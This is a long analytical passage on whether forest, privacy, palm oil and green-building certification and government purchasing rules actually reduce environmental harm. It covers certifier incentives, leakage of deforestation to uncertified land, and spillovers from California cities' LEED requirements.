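Rico-Straffon and colleagues argue that certification could do harm even when a producer already meets the standard. The firm may win more customers by using the certificate to advertise its good practice, and may then cut more timber. This can happen even if the label on the certified timber is accurate.

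Suppose a firm cuts 40 units of timber a year in a concession that already meets the standard and 60 units elsewhere. It certifies the first concession without changing anything there, and the label improves the whole company's reputation. Sales of certified timber rise to 44 units and sales of uncertified timber to 70. The firm's annual cut has grown from 100 to 114 units, and most of the increase comes from the forests it manages less well. Cutting the extra certified timber may also do some damage.

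Rico-Straffon and colleagues suggest this as a possibility, but they lacked the data on firms to test it. Their comparison of concessions would also miss extra logging that the firm spread across all its sites. If the firm's new customers would otherwise have bought from a rival, the rise in its output overstates the rise in total harm. The researchers expect the opposite in small firms with only a few concessions that did not already meet the standard.

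### When worse sellers seek the certificate

Selection favours good producers in the forest examples, but it can also favour bad ones. TRUSTe, an American organisation, awarded websites a privacy seal to display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*, Edelman (2011) compared sites that held the seal with other sites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. He rated 5.4 per cent of the certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the uncertified ones. The gap remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites, so it was not merely due to simple personal pages, which rarely cause trouble or apply for seals.

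A well-known shop gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, whereas a questionable site gains a lot. If the certifier hardly checks applicants, the seal costs both about the same, so the questionable site has more reason to apply. Edelman's comparison does not show that the seal made any site worse. The ratings also covered more than privacy, so a site could comply with TRUSTe's rules and still send visitors a lot of unwanted email. But visitors who took the seal as a sign of general safety would have done better to avoid the sites that displayed it.

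In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe with deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but according to the Commission, it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the charges.

### Standards, audits and who pays

A strict standard discourages bad producers because they have the most to change. FSC requires firms to obey the law and to meet social and environmental standards that go further. Rico-Straffon and colleagues note that in Peru, a firm may have to put workers on the payroll and provide health benefits, which is uncommon in uncertified concessions. TRUSTe, by contrast, mainly required a site to disclose and follow its own privacy policy, so a site with intrusive practices could qualify by describing them.

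Even a strict standard needs auditors who check compliance. FSC sends auditors into the forest, whereas TRUSTe issued privacy seals without much verification. Edelman found that a rival seal, BBBOnLine, did not attract worse sites, which he attributed to closer checks on applicants.

The certifier must also be willing to take certificates away. In the Peruvian study area, where only 34 concessions ever held an FSC certificate, certificates were suspended for violations in five cases between 2009 and 2014. Edelman reported that TRUSTe had received more than 3,000 complaints since 2003 and had not revoked a seal over any of them.

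Certificate holders paid for certification under both FSC and TRUSTe. This arrangement gives any certifier a reason to be lenient, especially if clients can switch to another certifier. But an accreditation body oversees FSC's certification bodies, whereas TRUSTe wrote its own rules, judged the applicants and collected their fees.

The best evidence that it matters who pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements.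 The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. A government that requires certificates could copy the whole arrangement by charging suppliers a fixed fee and choosing the auditors itself.

### Whether scrutiny changes conduct

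The Gujarat factories cut their pollution although the legal limits stayed the same. This supports a reply to the argument from selection, which is that an audit can change what a producer does even if the standard adds few new requirements, because many producers break existing rules. When Peruvian government inspectors visited logging concessions, they found irregularities in most of them, and about 60 per cent of the timber they inspected was illegal. Enforcing a certificate that required only legal logging would change a great deal there, even though it would add no new rules.

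Rana and Sills give a similar explanation for their later results in Brazil. The uncertified forests in their comparison were also designated for sustainable management, but their managers had not invited FSC to audit them. Rana and Sills conclude that certification can help most where government is weak and the pressure to clear land is high. On that view, it should add less in a country like Sweden, where the state already enforces its forest law.

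Public scrutiny can work without a certificate. The Joint Solutions Project in Chile followed a campaign in which environmental groups bought advertisements in the *New York Times* urging Americans to insist on FSC-certified Chilean timber. Home Depot then helped bring the companies and campaigners together. The companies that signed had been clearing forest at high rates, so this pressure reached the poor performers that voluntary certification tends to miss.

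The main evidence against relying on scrutiny alone comes from Peru. Logging there was often illegal and government enforcement was weak, so outside auditors should have had plenty to correct. FSC auditors visited every year and some firms lost their certificates, but Rico-Straffon and colleagues did not detect a significant reduction in forest loss from certification.

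## Whether harm moves to uncertified producers

Certification seems to reduce forest loss modestly in some places, but the overall benefit would be small if uncertified producers cleared more forest as a result. Some researchers look for this displacement in national forest-loss totals, which include any clearing that moves from certified to uncertified forest in the same country. Others study the places where displaced clearing is most likely, such as the land around a certified palm oil mill.

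### Certification and national forest loss

Three country-level studies use satellite records of tree cover, and none finds that countries lose less forest when they certify more of it. The earliest, by Yamamoto and Matsumoto, covers 2002 to 2011 and controls for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected every country in the same year. Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (2026), report that this study also found evidence of leakage into uncertified areas. This is the most direct country-level support for displacement, but Taylor and colleagues do not say how large the leakage was. Country-level studies can only infer leakage, because neither FSC nor PEFC publishes complete maps of the forests it certifies.

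Dröge and colleagues found no benefit from certification in any of the three models they ran on data from 2005 to 2019. The first covered all tree-cover loss in 122 countries, the second only the loss attributed to forestry, and the third net change in 113 countries between 2000 and 2020, which allows for regrowth. In the first model, countries with more PEFC certification lost slightly more forest, and in the second the same was true of both schemes. Both results were statistically significant, but 10 per cent more certification went with less than 0.01 per cent more loss. Certification probably did not cause this loss. Satellites record a clear-cut as loss even if the owner replants it, so a country with a large timber industry will tend to have both more certificates and more recorded loss.

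Taylor and colleagues compared annual forest loss in 91 countries, using data up to 2023, with the share of land certified the year before. They separated fires from other causes of loss and controlled for income, population, farmland and wood production. Neither certification scheme was associated with lower loss. They also tested whether certification or legal protection worked better in some kinds of country, such as richer or more heavily forested ones. Three of the 36 tests were significant, where about two would be expected by chance alone, and none of the three involved FSC.

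Two other studies had more favourable results. Damette and Delacote compared 87 countries in 2005 and found less deforestation where FSC certification was more common, but not where PEFC certification was. Boubacar and Sissoko, in *Sustainable forest management through certification and wood products trade* (2025), followed 70 countries from 2000 to 2021. With other national characteristics held constant, each additional percentage point of forest under FSC certification was associated with about 9,100 hectares a year less net forest loss, or more net gain.

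Both favourable studies rely on figures that governments report to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The FAO defines forest by land use, so a clear-cut area still counts as forest if the owner intends to keep it for forestry. Dröge and colleagues argue that such figures can exaggerate the benefits of certification and hide degradation and the spread of plantations. For example, when Chilean companies replaced natural forest with pine, the country's forest area may not have fallen by this measure.

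Boubacar and Sissoko's more detailed results also weaken their case. The effect was not statistically significant in tropical countries, and in countries with little FSC certification, more certification was associated with a worse change in forest area. They measured that change in hectares rather than as a share of each country's forest, even though a percentage point of forest is a far larger area in Brazil than in a small country.

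Satellite figures have the opposite bias, because they count planned harvests as losses. Between 2000 and 2020 the world lost 459 million hectares of tree cover, but the net loss after regrowth and replanting was only 101 million. Dröge and colleagues' third model largely avoids this problem by using net change. It still shows no benefit from certification, although it has only one observation per country. The satellite studies are more convincing overall because they measure forests the same way everywhere and do not depend on government reports.

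### Why a null result does not prove leakage

A country-level study could miss a real benefit even if nothing leaked. Suppose a country loses 1 per cent of its forest a year and has certified a tenth of it, which is roughly the certified share worldwide. Certification halves the loss in the certified forest, a larger effect than most studies of individual forests have found. The national rate then depends on leakage:

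| Leakage | National forest loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95% |
| 50% | 0.975% |
| 100% | 1% |

These differences are small compared with ordinary year-to-year variation. Taylor and colleagues found that annual canopy loss worldwide ranged from 21 to 32 million hectares between 2013 and 2023. A national study might well find no effect in any of the three cases, so we cannot infer from the null result which one is true.

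Most certified forest is also in Europe and North America, where governments are better at preventing illegal clearing, so certification has less to prevent. In the tropics, farmers clear much of the forest that disappears, and even a logging certificate that worked perfectly might not stop them from clearing neighbouring land. Dröge and colleagues cite an estimate that commodities such as beef, soy and palm oil account for about 27 per cent of global forest loss and forestry for 26 per cent.

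The data are too coarse to settle the question. Dröge and colleagues divided the area each scheme reported as certified by the forest area on a satellite map. For at least one country and year, this put FSC certification at 154 per cent of the forest, presumably because the scheme had certified land that the map did not count as forest. Taylor and colleagues could detect only the complete removal of the canopy, not lighter damage to standing forest. They also found about 125,000 hectares of forest loss recorded as not caused by fire in Australia's protected areas in 2020, a year of severe wildfires, and concluded that the satellite data had probably missed some of the burning.

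Taylor and colleagues' statistical model may also miss a gradual benefit. They gave each country its own curved trend to avoid attributing unrelated national changes to certification. But if certification spread slowly and forest loss slowly fell as a result, much of that fall would be counted as part of the trend. The decline in FSC-certified area during the period came mainly from the suspension of certificates in Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine, which was unrelated to how well the forests were managed.

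They also found no link between legal protection and lower forest loss, although two studies they cite found large reductions in protected areas. One estimates that loss was about 72 per cent lower than on unprotected land, and the other that protection prevented about 30 per cent of the loss that would otherwise have occurred. The results may differ because clearing moved from protected to unprotected land, but the country-level method may also be too weak to detect even large local effects.

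National comparisons are also misleading if the harm moves abroad. Suppose loggers in a country with many certificates cut less, and loggers in a country with few certificates cut more to replace the missing timber. The extra logging in the second country would widen the gap between the two and make certification look more effective than it is. Even the favourable studies therefore cannot rule out leakage across borders.

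### Logging restrictions and the Pacific Northwest

Researchers have a better estimate for a case in which a government restricted logging. Balmford and colleagues cite figures from a 2004 paper by Wear and Murray on the protection of old-growth forest in the US Pacific Northwest. The restrictions reduced the region's annual harvest by about 2.1 billion board-feet. (A board-foot is the volume of a plank one foot square and one inch thick.) Loggers elsewhere in North America cut 1.7 billion board-feet more softwood in response, which replaced about 81 per cent of the lost harvest.

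The Pacific Northwest estimate is close to the 88 per cent that the formula for withdrawn supply gives using published elasticities for North American softwood. The agreement is encouraging, but the two figures are not independent, because Murray helped to produce both that estimate and the work that supplied the elasticities. Estimates of this kind also depend on economic models.

Balmford and colleagues call this market leakage and distinguish it from activity-shifting leakage, in which the people who had to stop move elsewhere. A study of 423 protected areas in East Africa found signs of activity-shifting leakage. Forest loss just outside their boundaries was often higher than the regional average, particularly around national parks that had slowed clearing inside. It is hard to show that the parks caused this, because demand for land may already have been rising around them.

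The 81 per cent is also a share of timber, but the harm depends on where the replacement logging happens. Balmford and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical projects that each return 1,000 square kilometres of farmland to nature, assuming that farmers elsewhere replace all the lost crops. If the land is Brazilian soy fields, the gain for wildlife in Brazil probably exceeds the losses abroad, because much of the replacement soy grows in countries with fewer species at risk. If the land is British arable fields, the losses abroad substantially exceed the gain at home. Leakage measured in crops is 100 per cent in both cases, but leakage measured in harm to wildlife is below 100 per cent for the Brazilian project and above 100 per cent for the British one.

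### Why a purchasing rule may leak less

A government that refuses uncertified timber reduces demand, whereas the Pacific Northwest restrictions reduced supply. With the same softwood elasticities, reducing demand should cause much less leakage. Balmford and colleagues also expect less leakage when demand falls along with output. One of their examples is a limit on gathering firewood combined with stoves that burn less wood.

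But a certification requirement can also restrict supply if producers have to sell less to meet the standard. Suppose a forest yields 100 units of timber a year and does 100 units of harm. To get a certificate, the owner protects some areas and cuts more carefully elsewhere, which lowers the harvest to 90 and the harm to 60. With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of −0.5, other loggers replace two thirds of the missing 10 units of timber. If each replacement unit does one unit of harm, they add about 6.7 units of harm, so leakage is 17 per cent of the 40 units avoided in the certified forest.

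If the owner instead achieves the same reduction in harm only by cutting 40 fewer units, other loggers replace about 26.7 of them, and leakage is 67 per cent. A standard that changes how producers work should therefore cause less leakage than one that mainly limits how much they produce.

Balmford and colleagues warn that some projects reporting almost no lost production have prevented leakage, while others have had little effect. Low leakage therefore indicates success only if there is separate evidence that the certified producer changed something.

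### Palm oil in Borneo

Certified palm oil resembles a purchasing rule more closely because buyers choose the certified product and uncertified growers remain free to sell to others. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), the main certification scheme, covered around 20 per cent of the world's palm oil in 2019. It certifies a mill together with its supply base, which consists of the company's plantations and its contracted smallholders. A certified producer may not clear primary forest or other forest of high conservation value in that supply base. Earlier studies found that certification reduced deforestation inside certified supply bases in Indonesia, but they did not examine deforestation outside them.

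Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, describe how certification might affect forest beyond the supply base. A company that cannot clear one site may use the money it would have spent there to clear forest on another of its plantations. RSPO tries to prevent this by barring members from clearing protected kinds of forest on their uncertified land too, but members can still clear other kinds of forest.

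Independent growers near the mill may also respond, because they sell their palm fruit locally and the mill strongly influences the price they get. If a certified mill refuses fruit from illegally planted land, that fruit loses value and growers have less reason to clear forest for it. But if the standard prevents a mill from planting part of its own land, the mill may have spare capacity and offer its neighbours higher prices for their fruit, which encourages them to plant more.

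Heilmayr and colleagues studied forest loss in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, from 2009 to 2016 to see which effects prevailed. They placed a grid of points two kilometres apart over all land within 82 kilometres of a palm oil mill and used satellite data to find whether and when each forested point lost its trees. They then examined whether loss depended on a point's exposure to certification, through either the company that held the land or certified mills nearby.

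Spillovers from certification reduced deforestation in Indonesia's forest estate, the land the government designates as forest, and increased it on land zoned for agriculture. One possible explanation is that RSPO asks certified mills to buy fruit from legal sources, and smallholders in the forest estate are unlikely to be able to get title to their land. Some growers may therefore have cleared forest on agricultural land, where it was legal, instead.

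That is an improvement if the standard is meant to help a government enforce its zoning, but it does little for a buyer who wants to protect forest if the trees on the farmland were just as valuable.

Heilmayr and colleagues added the forest saved inside supply bases to the spillovers outside them. The total effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero and small compared with all the deforestation in Kalimantan's palm oil concessions. This does not show that leakage was 100 per cent, because certification may have saved some forest without noticeably changing total deforestation in an industry where most producers were uncertified.

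The study also could not measure displacement outside Kalimantan. Heilmayr and colleagues note that if certified companies plant less oil palm, world vegetable oil prices may rise and encourage farmers in other countries to clear land. This would be leakage like that in the Pacific Northwest, caused by a shortage rather than by the resale of rejected palm oil.

Displacement did not appear near certified coffee in Ethiopia, where farmers grow the crop under forest trees. *Coffee Certification and Forest Quality* reports that natural forest within 100 metres of certified coffee areas degraded less than similar forest elsewhere, whereas it should have degraded more if farmers had shifted damage there. The benefit faded beyond 100 metres. The comparison is good evidence against displacement to the immediate surroundings, but it would not reveal farmers who moved to a different forest or buyers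 who switched to coffee from another region.

### Soy, cattle and gaps in coverage

A purchasing rule can work more like a logging restriction if almost every buyer adopts it. Under Brazil's soy moratorium, which began in 2006, major traders agreed not to buy soybeans grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. They withdrew demand, as a government does when it refuses uncertified timber, but if most of a region's buyers join, a farmer who clears forest has few customers left. If covered buyers account for 90 per cent of purchases, and the elasticities of supply and demand are 1 and −0.5, the remaining buyers would take up only about 5 per cent of what the others refused.

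The agreement then works much like a ban on growing soy on that land, but it does not reduce world demand for soybeans. Farmers have a reason to plant more in places the agreement does not cover, such as the Cerrado, the savanna that borders the Amazon. Little forest may be lost if they use existing fields, but if they buy pasture, the ranchers who sell it may clear forest to replace it. Wide coverage therefore prevents displacement through sales to uncovered buyers, but it does not stop production from moving to uncovered land.

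Cattle are harder to control because an animal may live on several ranches before slaughter. Brazilian meatpackers have agreed to avoid cattle from recently deforested ranches, but a slaughterhouse that checks only the last ranch will not know where the animal was born. A rancher can raise calves on newly cleared land and sell them to a compliant ranch for fattening. If 60 of every 100 animals came from newly cleared land but all 100 were fattened on compliant ranches, the slaughterhouse's records would show no deforestation.

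This kind of displacement can happen whenever nobody inspects an earlier stage of production, even if prices and buyers stay the same. Chain-of-custody certificates are meant to close this gap for timber by tracing wood back to the forest. A cattle agreement would need records for each animal from birth, or checks on every ranch that supplied the final ranch.

The estimates of displacement for timber, palm oil and coffee differ in what they measure and in how far they apply to a purchasing rule:

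| Scheme | Restricts supply or withdraws demand | Displacement route | Measured leakage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-growth logging restrictions in the US Pacific Northwest | Restricts supply | Loggers elsewhere in North America cut more | About 81% of the timber | Moderate for timber; low as a guide to purchasing rules |
| FSC and PEFC, compared across countries | Mainly withdraws demand; may also reduce certified harvests | Forest loss moves to uncertified land | Yamamoto and Matsumoto report some leakage; the null results give no rate | Low |
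| RSPO palm oil in Kalimantan | Both | Clearing increases on land zoned for agriculture | No percentage; the net saving of forest was indistinguishable from zero | Moderate for the local pattern; low for the effect worldwide |
| Certified forest coffee in Ethiopia | Mainly withdraws demand | Farmers damage neighbouring forest | None found within 100 metres | Moderate nearby; low further away |

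## What government purchasing rules did to the timber and building markets

Studies of palm oil, coffee and logging restrictions give only indirect evidence about purchasing rules. In research on the rules themselves, European governments' timber policies had no clear effect on import statistics, but Californian cities that required a green certificate for their own buildings appear to have led private developers to seek it too.

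### What counted as proof

Britain required central government departments to buy timber that was both legal and sustainable. Martin and Ghazali (2015) describe the policy in *The Impact of Timber Procurement Policies*, a study for the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), an intergovernmental body whose members produce or import tropical timber. A government advisory service, the Central Point of Expertise on Timber, judged which certificates met the policy's definitions. It accepted FSC and PEFC labels if at least 70 per cent of the material came from a certified source.

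The government's model contract required suppliers to keep records for six years after the last delivery and to produce evidence within 14 days of a department's request. If the evidence did not satisfy the department, the supplier had to pay an accredited body to investigate where the wood came from.

Suppliers were allowed to offer Category B evidence instead of a certificate, but Martin and Ghazali found no case in which officials had accepted it. Some contractors told Fripp and colleagues, who evaluated the British policy in 2010, that a site might refuse timber backed by this evidence on delivery. In practice, the policy came close to accepting only certificates. This raised demand for certificates and excluded producers who met the standard but could not afford the audit.

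Belgium's federal government issued a circular in November 2005 telling all its agencies to use only wood from sustainably managed forests. Bidders had to show a forest certificate and a matching chain-of-custody certificate. The circular named FSC and PEFC Belgium as acceptable and left decisions on other schemes to a committee. In 2008 the advisory group Proforest reviewed the policy for the government and found that the two named schemes did not fully match the circular's own criteria, that certified tropical timber was scarce, and that agencies would struggle to trace the wood in chipboard and fibreboard.

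Governments also disagreed about which certificates to accept. The Netherlands set up a committee to assess each scheme, and by August 2013 it accepted PEFC but not the Malaysian scheme that PEFC had endorsed. New Zealand accepted the Malaysian scheme. Malaysia then had 4.6 million hectares under PEFC certification and less than half a million under FSC, so most of its certified timber qualified for government purchases in New Zealand but not in the Netherlands.

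### How much of the market the rules reached

Martin and Ghazali concluded that the government probably bought less than 2 per cent of Belgium's timber. They based this on public investment, which averaged 1.7 per cent of GDP from 1999 to 2012, because timber mostly goes into buildings, furniture and other long-lasting goods. Supporters of timber purchasing policies often cite total public spending, which is about half of GDP in Belgium, but much of that money goes on benefits, salaries and debt.

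The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it treats a share of GDP as a share of the timber market. Private investment is also only a fraction of GDP, and by Martin and Ghazali's own figures the public sector made 6 to 10 per cent of all Belgian investment. But the circular bound only federal agencies, and the federal government accounts for less than a quarter of public spending. If its share of public investment is similar, it makes at most about 2.5 per cent of all investment. The estimate is therefore probably about right for federal purchases, though too low for the public sector as a whole.

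British timber traders told Fripp and colleagues that the public sector accounted for 20 to 40 per cent of sales. Martin and Ghazali also use this range for the broader share of sales that the policy affected directly or indirectly. The range is based on suppliers' impressions rather than sales records.

The indirect effect may well have been large. Contractors increasingly adopted their own policies preferring FSC or PEFC timber, because keeping to one product line instead of two was simpler and saved time. All the traders consulted said the government's policy had affected how they did business, yet many public bodies had not fully applied it. Fripp and colleagues concluded that the policy had achieved less than expected through direct spending but more than expected in the wider market. However, traders may have credited the policy with changes that campaigners and large retailers would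 have brought about anyway.

Similarly, in Belgium, ministers, wood-trade associations and building trades signed an accord in 2011 that covered all the timber the signatories sold, whoever bought it. They pledged to raise the share from sustainably managed forests to 23.5 per cent by the end of 2012 and 35 per cent by the end of 2018. Martin and Ghazali give some of the credit to the purchasing policy and the public debate around it.

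### Belgium compared with Italy

To see whether the Belgian policy affected imports, Martin and Ghazali compared Belgium with Italy, which had no such policy. They used customs figures for wood products ranging from logs and plywood to doors and kitchenware. Between 1999 and 2012, the value of imports from ITTO's tropical producer members fell by 13 per cent in Belgium and by 58 per cent in Italy. Imports fell more steeply in Spain, which also had no policy, than in the countries that had one. Poland had no policy either, but its economy kept growing and its imports rose.

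Martin and Ghazali concluded that recession explained most of the decline. When ITTO (2015) announced the study, it described the effects of purchasing policies as "largely swamped" by wider economic changes and market shifts.

That is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test. It starts six years before the Belgian circular and ends after a recession that hit Italy's construction and furniture industries especially hard. Taken at face value, it would even suggest that the policy protected tropical imports. Other dates give a different picture:

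| Change in the value of wood imports from tropical producers | Belgium | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2012, as in the study | −13% | −58% |
| 2005 to 2012, from the year of the circular | −7% | −63% |
| 2005 to 2008, before the worst of the recession | −24% | −18% |

Between 2005 and 2008, Belgian imports fell faster than Italian ones, as one would expect if the policy had put buyers off. Federal purchases were too small to cause this "chill", so Martin and Ghazali attribute it to uncertainty in the wider market around the time the policy came in. With only two countries, though, a gap of six percentage points could have many causes. Belgian imports recovered after 2009 while the policy was still in force, so a large and lasting effect is unlikely.

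Tropical imports are also a poor measure of success. The policy called for certified timber, not less tropical timber, so it could have fully succeeded with imports unchanged. Sales of certified timber would be a better measure, but neither FSC nor PEFC reported the volumes sold. The study therefore cannot detect a modest shift towards certified wood, and it has no data on effects in the forests.

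The import figures suggest that other forces mattered more than federal orders. Belgian imports from the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose from €2 million in 1999 to €16 million in 2012, although that country had no certified forest in 2013. Imports from Gabon rose from €3 million to €25 million after Gabon banned log exports, mostly because of sawn timber. Italian firms held 2,317 chain-of-custody certificates in 2013, against 548 in Belgium, without any purchasing policy to encourage them.

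### Where the timber could go instead

Tropical exporters had customers outside Europe. The export earnings of ITTO's producer members rose from $8.3 billion in 2001 to $12.3 billion in 2011, even as their sales to the EU declined. By then China had become the world's largest importer of wood products and India the thirteenth largest. A producer that did not want to certify could sell there instead. But demand in both countries grew mainly because their economies did, so the extra sales do not measure how much timber the purchasing rules diverted.

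Some tropical timber also reached Europe through China. Belgium's imports of Chinese wood products rose from €28 million in 1999 to €200 million in 2012, and Chinese manufacturers made some of these goods from tropical wood. Customs figures list such products as Chinese, so they overstate Europe's move away from tropical timber.

Uncertified timber can also stay in the country where it grew. Eba'a Atyi, Assembe-Mvondo and colleagues (2013), in *Impacts of international timber procurement policies on Central Africa's forestry sector*, examined Cameroon's agreement with the EU on licensing legal timber. They expected industrial concession holders, who export, to gain the most, and community forests to gain hardly anything. They also expected forest managers and governments to face huge costs, and thought small loggers, the main suppliers of the domestic market, might lose part of their livelihood.

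These were expectations, since no country had issued a licence under such an agreement by mid-2014, and they concern a licensing scheme more than a purchasing rule. But they show how a rule made for European buyers can divide producers into large exporters who comply and small firms that keep selling at home. European trade figures would not include any harm that shifted to producers' home markets.

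Other buyers may have given up tropical wood altogether. Between 1999 and 2011, the value of Belgium's tropical plywood imports fell by 36 per cent, while non-tropical hardwood plywood rose from 9 to 26 per cent of all plywood imports. However, imports of tropical sawn timber rose by 45 per cent, which doesn't fit a general move away from tropical wood. Imports of tropical logs halved, but the fall came in 2002, three years before the circular, and Martin and Ghazali attribute it largely to Indonesia's restrictions on log exports. Temperate woods also compete with tropical ones on appearance, technical qualities and price, as Dovetail Partners point out, so builders may switch for reasons unrelated to certification.

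### Why governments turned to market-access laws

Governments introduced most of their timber purchasing policies between 1999 and 2005. Martin and Ghazali write that international attention then moved to the role of forests in climate change, and that several governments began to treat legal logging as a necessary first step. Governments needed market-access laws to achieve that aim, because producers who didn't need public orders could ignore purchasing rules.

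The United States acted first, in 2008, when Congress extended the Lacey Act to timber harvested in breach of foreign laws. The act, passed in 1900, originally stopped hunters from escaping prosecution by taking illegally killed game across state lines. Importers must now declare the species and country of harvest, and take reasonable care to check that the wood is legal. Offenders can lose the timber, pay fines or go to prison.

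The EU Timber Regulation bans illegally harvested timber from the EU market. The firm that first sells the timber there must gather information about its origin, assess the risk that it is illegal and reduce that risk where necessary. An FSC or PEFC certificate helps but is not sufficient proof. The Timber Regulation and the Lacey Act require only that timber be logged legally. This is a lower standard than the sustainable forestry Britain and Belgium asked for in their purchasing rules, because a country's law may allow a landowner to clear the forest.

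The EU Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023 to replace the Timber Regulation, deals with that weakness. It covers wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soy, and bars goods from land deforested after 2020 even if the clearing was legal. The EU has postponed it more than once. A postponement agreed in December 2025 moved the start to 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized firms and to mid-2027 for most small ones, so by October 2026 nobody could observe how trade responded to the full set of duties.

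Market-access laws stop the resale of rejected timber to private buyers at home, but exporters can still send it to other countries. Trade totals don't reliably show how often this happens. US imports of wood products fell from $25.6 billion in 2005 to just under $12 billion in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the Lacey Act amendment had an effect. The market had already shrunk by more than $10 billion by the end of 2008, most of the trade was softwood from Canada, and tropical producers kept their share.

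African exports come closer to showing diversion. *Impact of market forces and government policies on the tropical timber trade*, a presentation summary from the trade association ATIBT, covers eight African countries that had timber agreements with the EU. Their exports to the EU fell sharply in 2009 and then gradually until 2015, while their exports elsewhere grew, especially to South-East Asia. The Timber Regulation cannot have caused the initial drop, because it took effect four years later, and ATIBT attributes part of the decline to Europe's weak economy. European companies hesitated to import in 2013 and 2014 while they set up their checks, but ATIBT reports that the regulation then stopped being an obstacle.

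Diversion becomes harder as more importing countries adopt similar laws. According to ATIBT, the EU, the United States, Australia, Japan and South Korea together took more than half of China's exports of wood and paper products. Chinese manufacturers that sell to these markets have much more reason to ask their suppliers for proof of legality than those that sell only within China.

### Green buildings in California

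Californian cities offer a better test than European timber, because some adopted a purchasing rule and many similar cities did not. Most of the rules required public buildings to meet Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), a standard that the non-profit US Green Building Council launched in 1998. A building earns points for features ranging from bicycle racks to cleaning up contaminated land. Architects, engineers and contractors can also take an exam to become LEED Accredited Professionals.

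Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, used data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008 to find out whether private developers built green when cities required it for public buildings. They excluded cities that also imposed green requirements on private buildings. Cities with a rule for public buildings were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of them with 180 others on population and on the Toyota Prius's share of cars, a sign of residents' environmental tastes. After matching, the two groups were also similar in income, education and support for environmental ballot measures.

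For each year that a rule had been in force, a city had 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED than its matches. That difference is large compared with the matched sample's average total of 7.4 over the whole period. Cities with a rule also had 0.56 more local-government registrations a year, so almost four extra private buildings accompanied each extra public one. An earlier version of the research, which measured the effect differently, found that LEED spread nearly twice as fast among private developers in cities with a rule, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013).

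Cities with a rule gained about nine more accredited professionals a year, although this estimate is less certain. Neighbouring cities without a rule also gained 12 per cent more private registrations and 10 per cent more accredited professionals than their own matched cities for each year the neighbour's rule was in place. These gains suggest that developers did not simply move their green projects into the cities with a rule, because that should have reduced registrations in the neighbouring cities.

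Matching cannot rule out that a city adopted the rule because its developers were already turning to green building. Simcoe and Toffel therefore also used panel data, which follow each city over time, to compare trends before and after the rule. These results were weaker. Private registrations sped up both in cities with a rule and in neighbouring cities, but the increase was statistically significant only in the neighbouring cities, which were a larger sample. Professionals in the neighbouring cities had also begun to seek accreditation at a faster rate before the rule took effect. Public debate about the rule may have prompted them, but some other local change could have encouraged both the rule and the rise in accreditation.

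### How public orders built local expertise

Simcoe and Toffel attribute the spread to city policies easing a shortage of local expertise. Developers hesitate to plan a LEED building if few nearby architects and contractors know the standard, and architects and contractors see little point in learning it until developers ask. A city that promises to certify its own buildings gives them a reason to learn. Private developers can then hire the same people, including for projects in neighboring cities.

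This explanation holds only if professionals attract developers and developers attract professionals. Simcoe and Toffel tested both effects with instrumental variables, which are outside influences that change the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through it. To estimate the effect of professionals on developers, they used the number of cities 25 to 50 miles away that had a rule. When such rules multiplied the accredited professionals within 25 miles of a city by about 2.7, the city gained 0.56 private registrations. To estimate the opposite effect, they used the amount of new construction, and found that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city.

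The distance assumption may not hold. Simcoe and Toffel found that the typical architect or contractor worked 28 miles from the building site, so professionals in the more distant cities could have served local developers. The estimate may therefore attribute some of these distant professionals' work to nearby ones. Even so, expertise would still have carried the standard from one city to another.

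Two other explanations fit the data less well. If the rules had mainly made people aware of LEED, private developers should have responded most in cities with greener residents, but they did not. If the rules had mainly lowered suppliers' prices, the effect should have been weaker in large cities, where competition was already strong, but it was not.

The study measures adoption of LEED rather than energy savings. Registering a building only declares an intention to certify it, and LEED rewards design features more than measured energy use. Simcoe and Toffel cite a study of 121 LEED projects that used 25 to 30 per cent less energy than the national average for comparable projects. Those projects volunteered their data, however, and owners whose buildings performed poorly had little reason to do so. Some developers may also have planned efficient buildings anyway and added the certificate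 once local architects knew how to get it. The evidence that the rule spread LEED certification is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduced environmental harm.

### Why builders responded more than loggers

Government is a much bigger customer for construction than for timber. Federal, state and local governments accounted for 26 per cent of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, while Belgium's federal agencies probably bought about 2 per cent of the country's timber. Developers also had a financial reason to certify, apart from government demand. LEED buildings rented for 3 to 5 per cent more, and the extra design work and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project, though materials could add more. By contrast, some tropical timber producers don't find certification profitable.

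LEED was also new and lacked trained people, and a few public contracts could help increase their number. Tropical timber producers lacked money and administrative capacity, and a Belgian order for door frames could do little to provide either. In 2013, tropical producer countries had about 14 million of the roughly 180 million hectares of certified forest in ITTO member countries. Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying their results where the government buys little, certification brings few direct benefits, or the standard is already mature.

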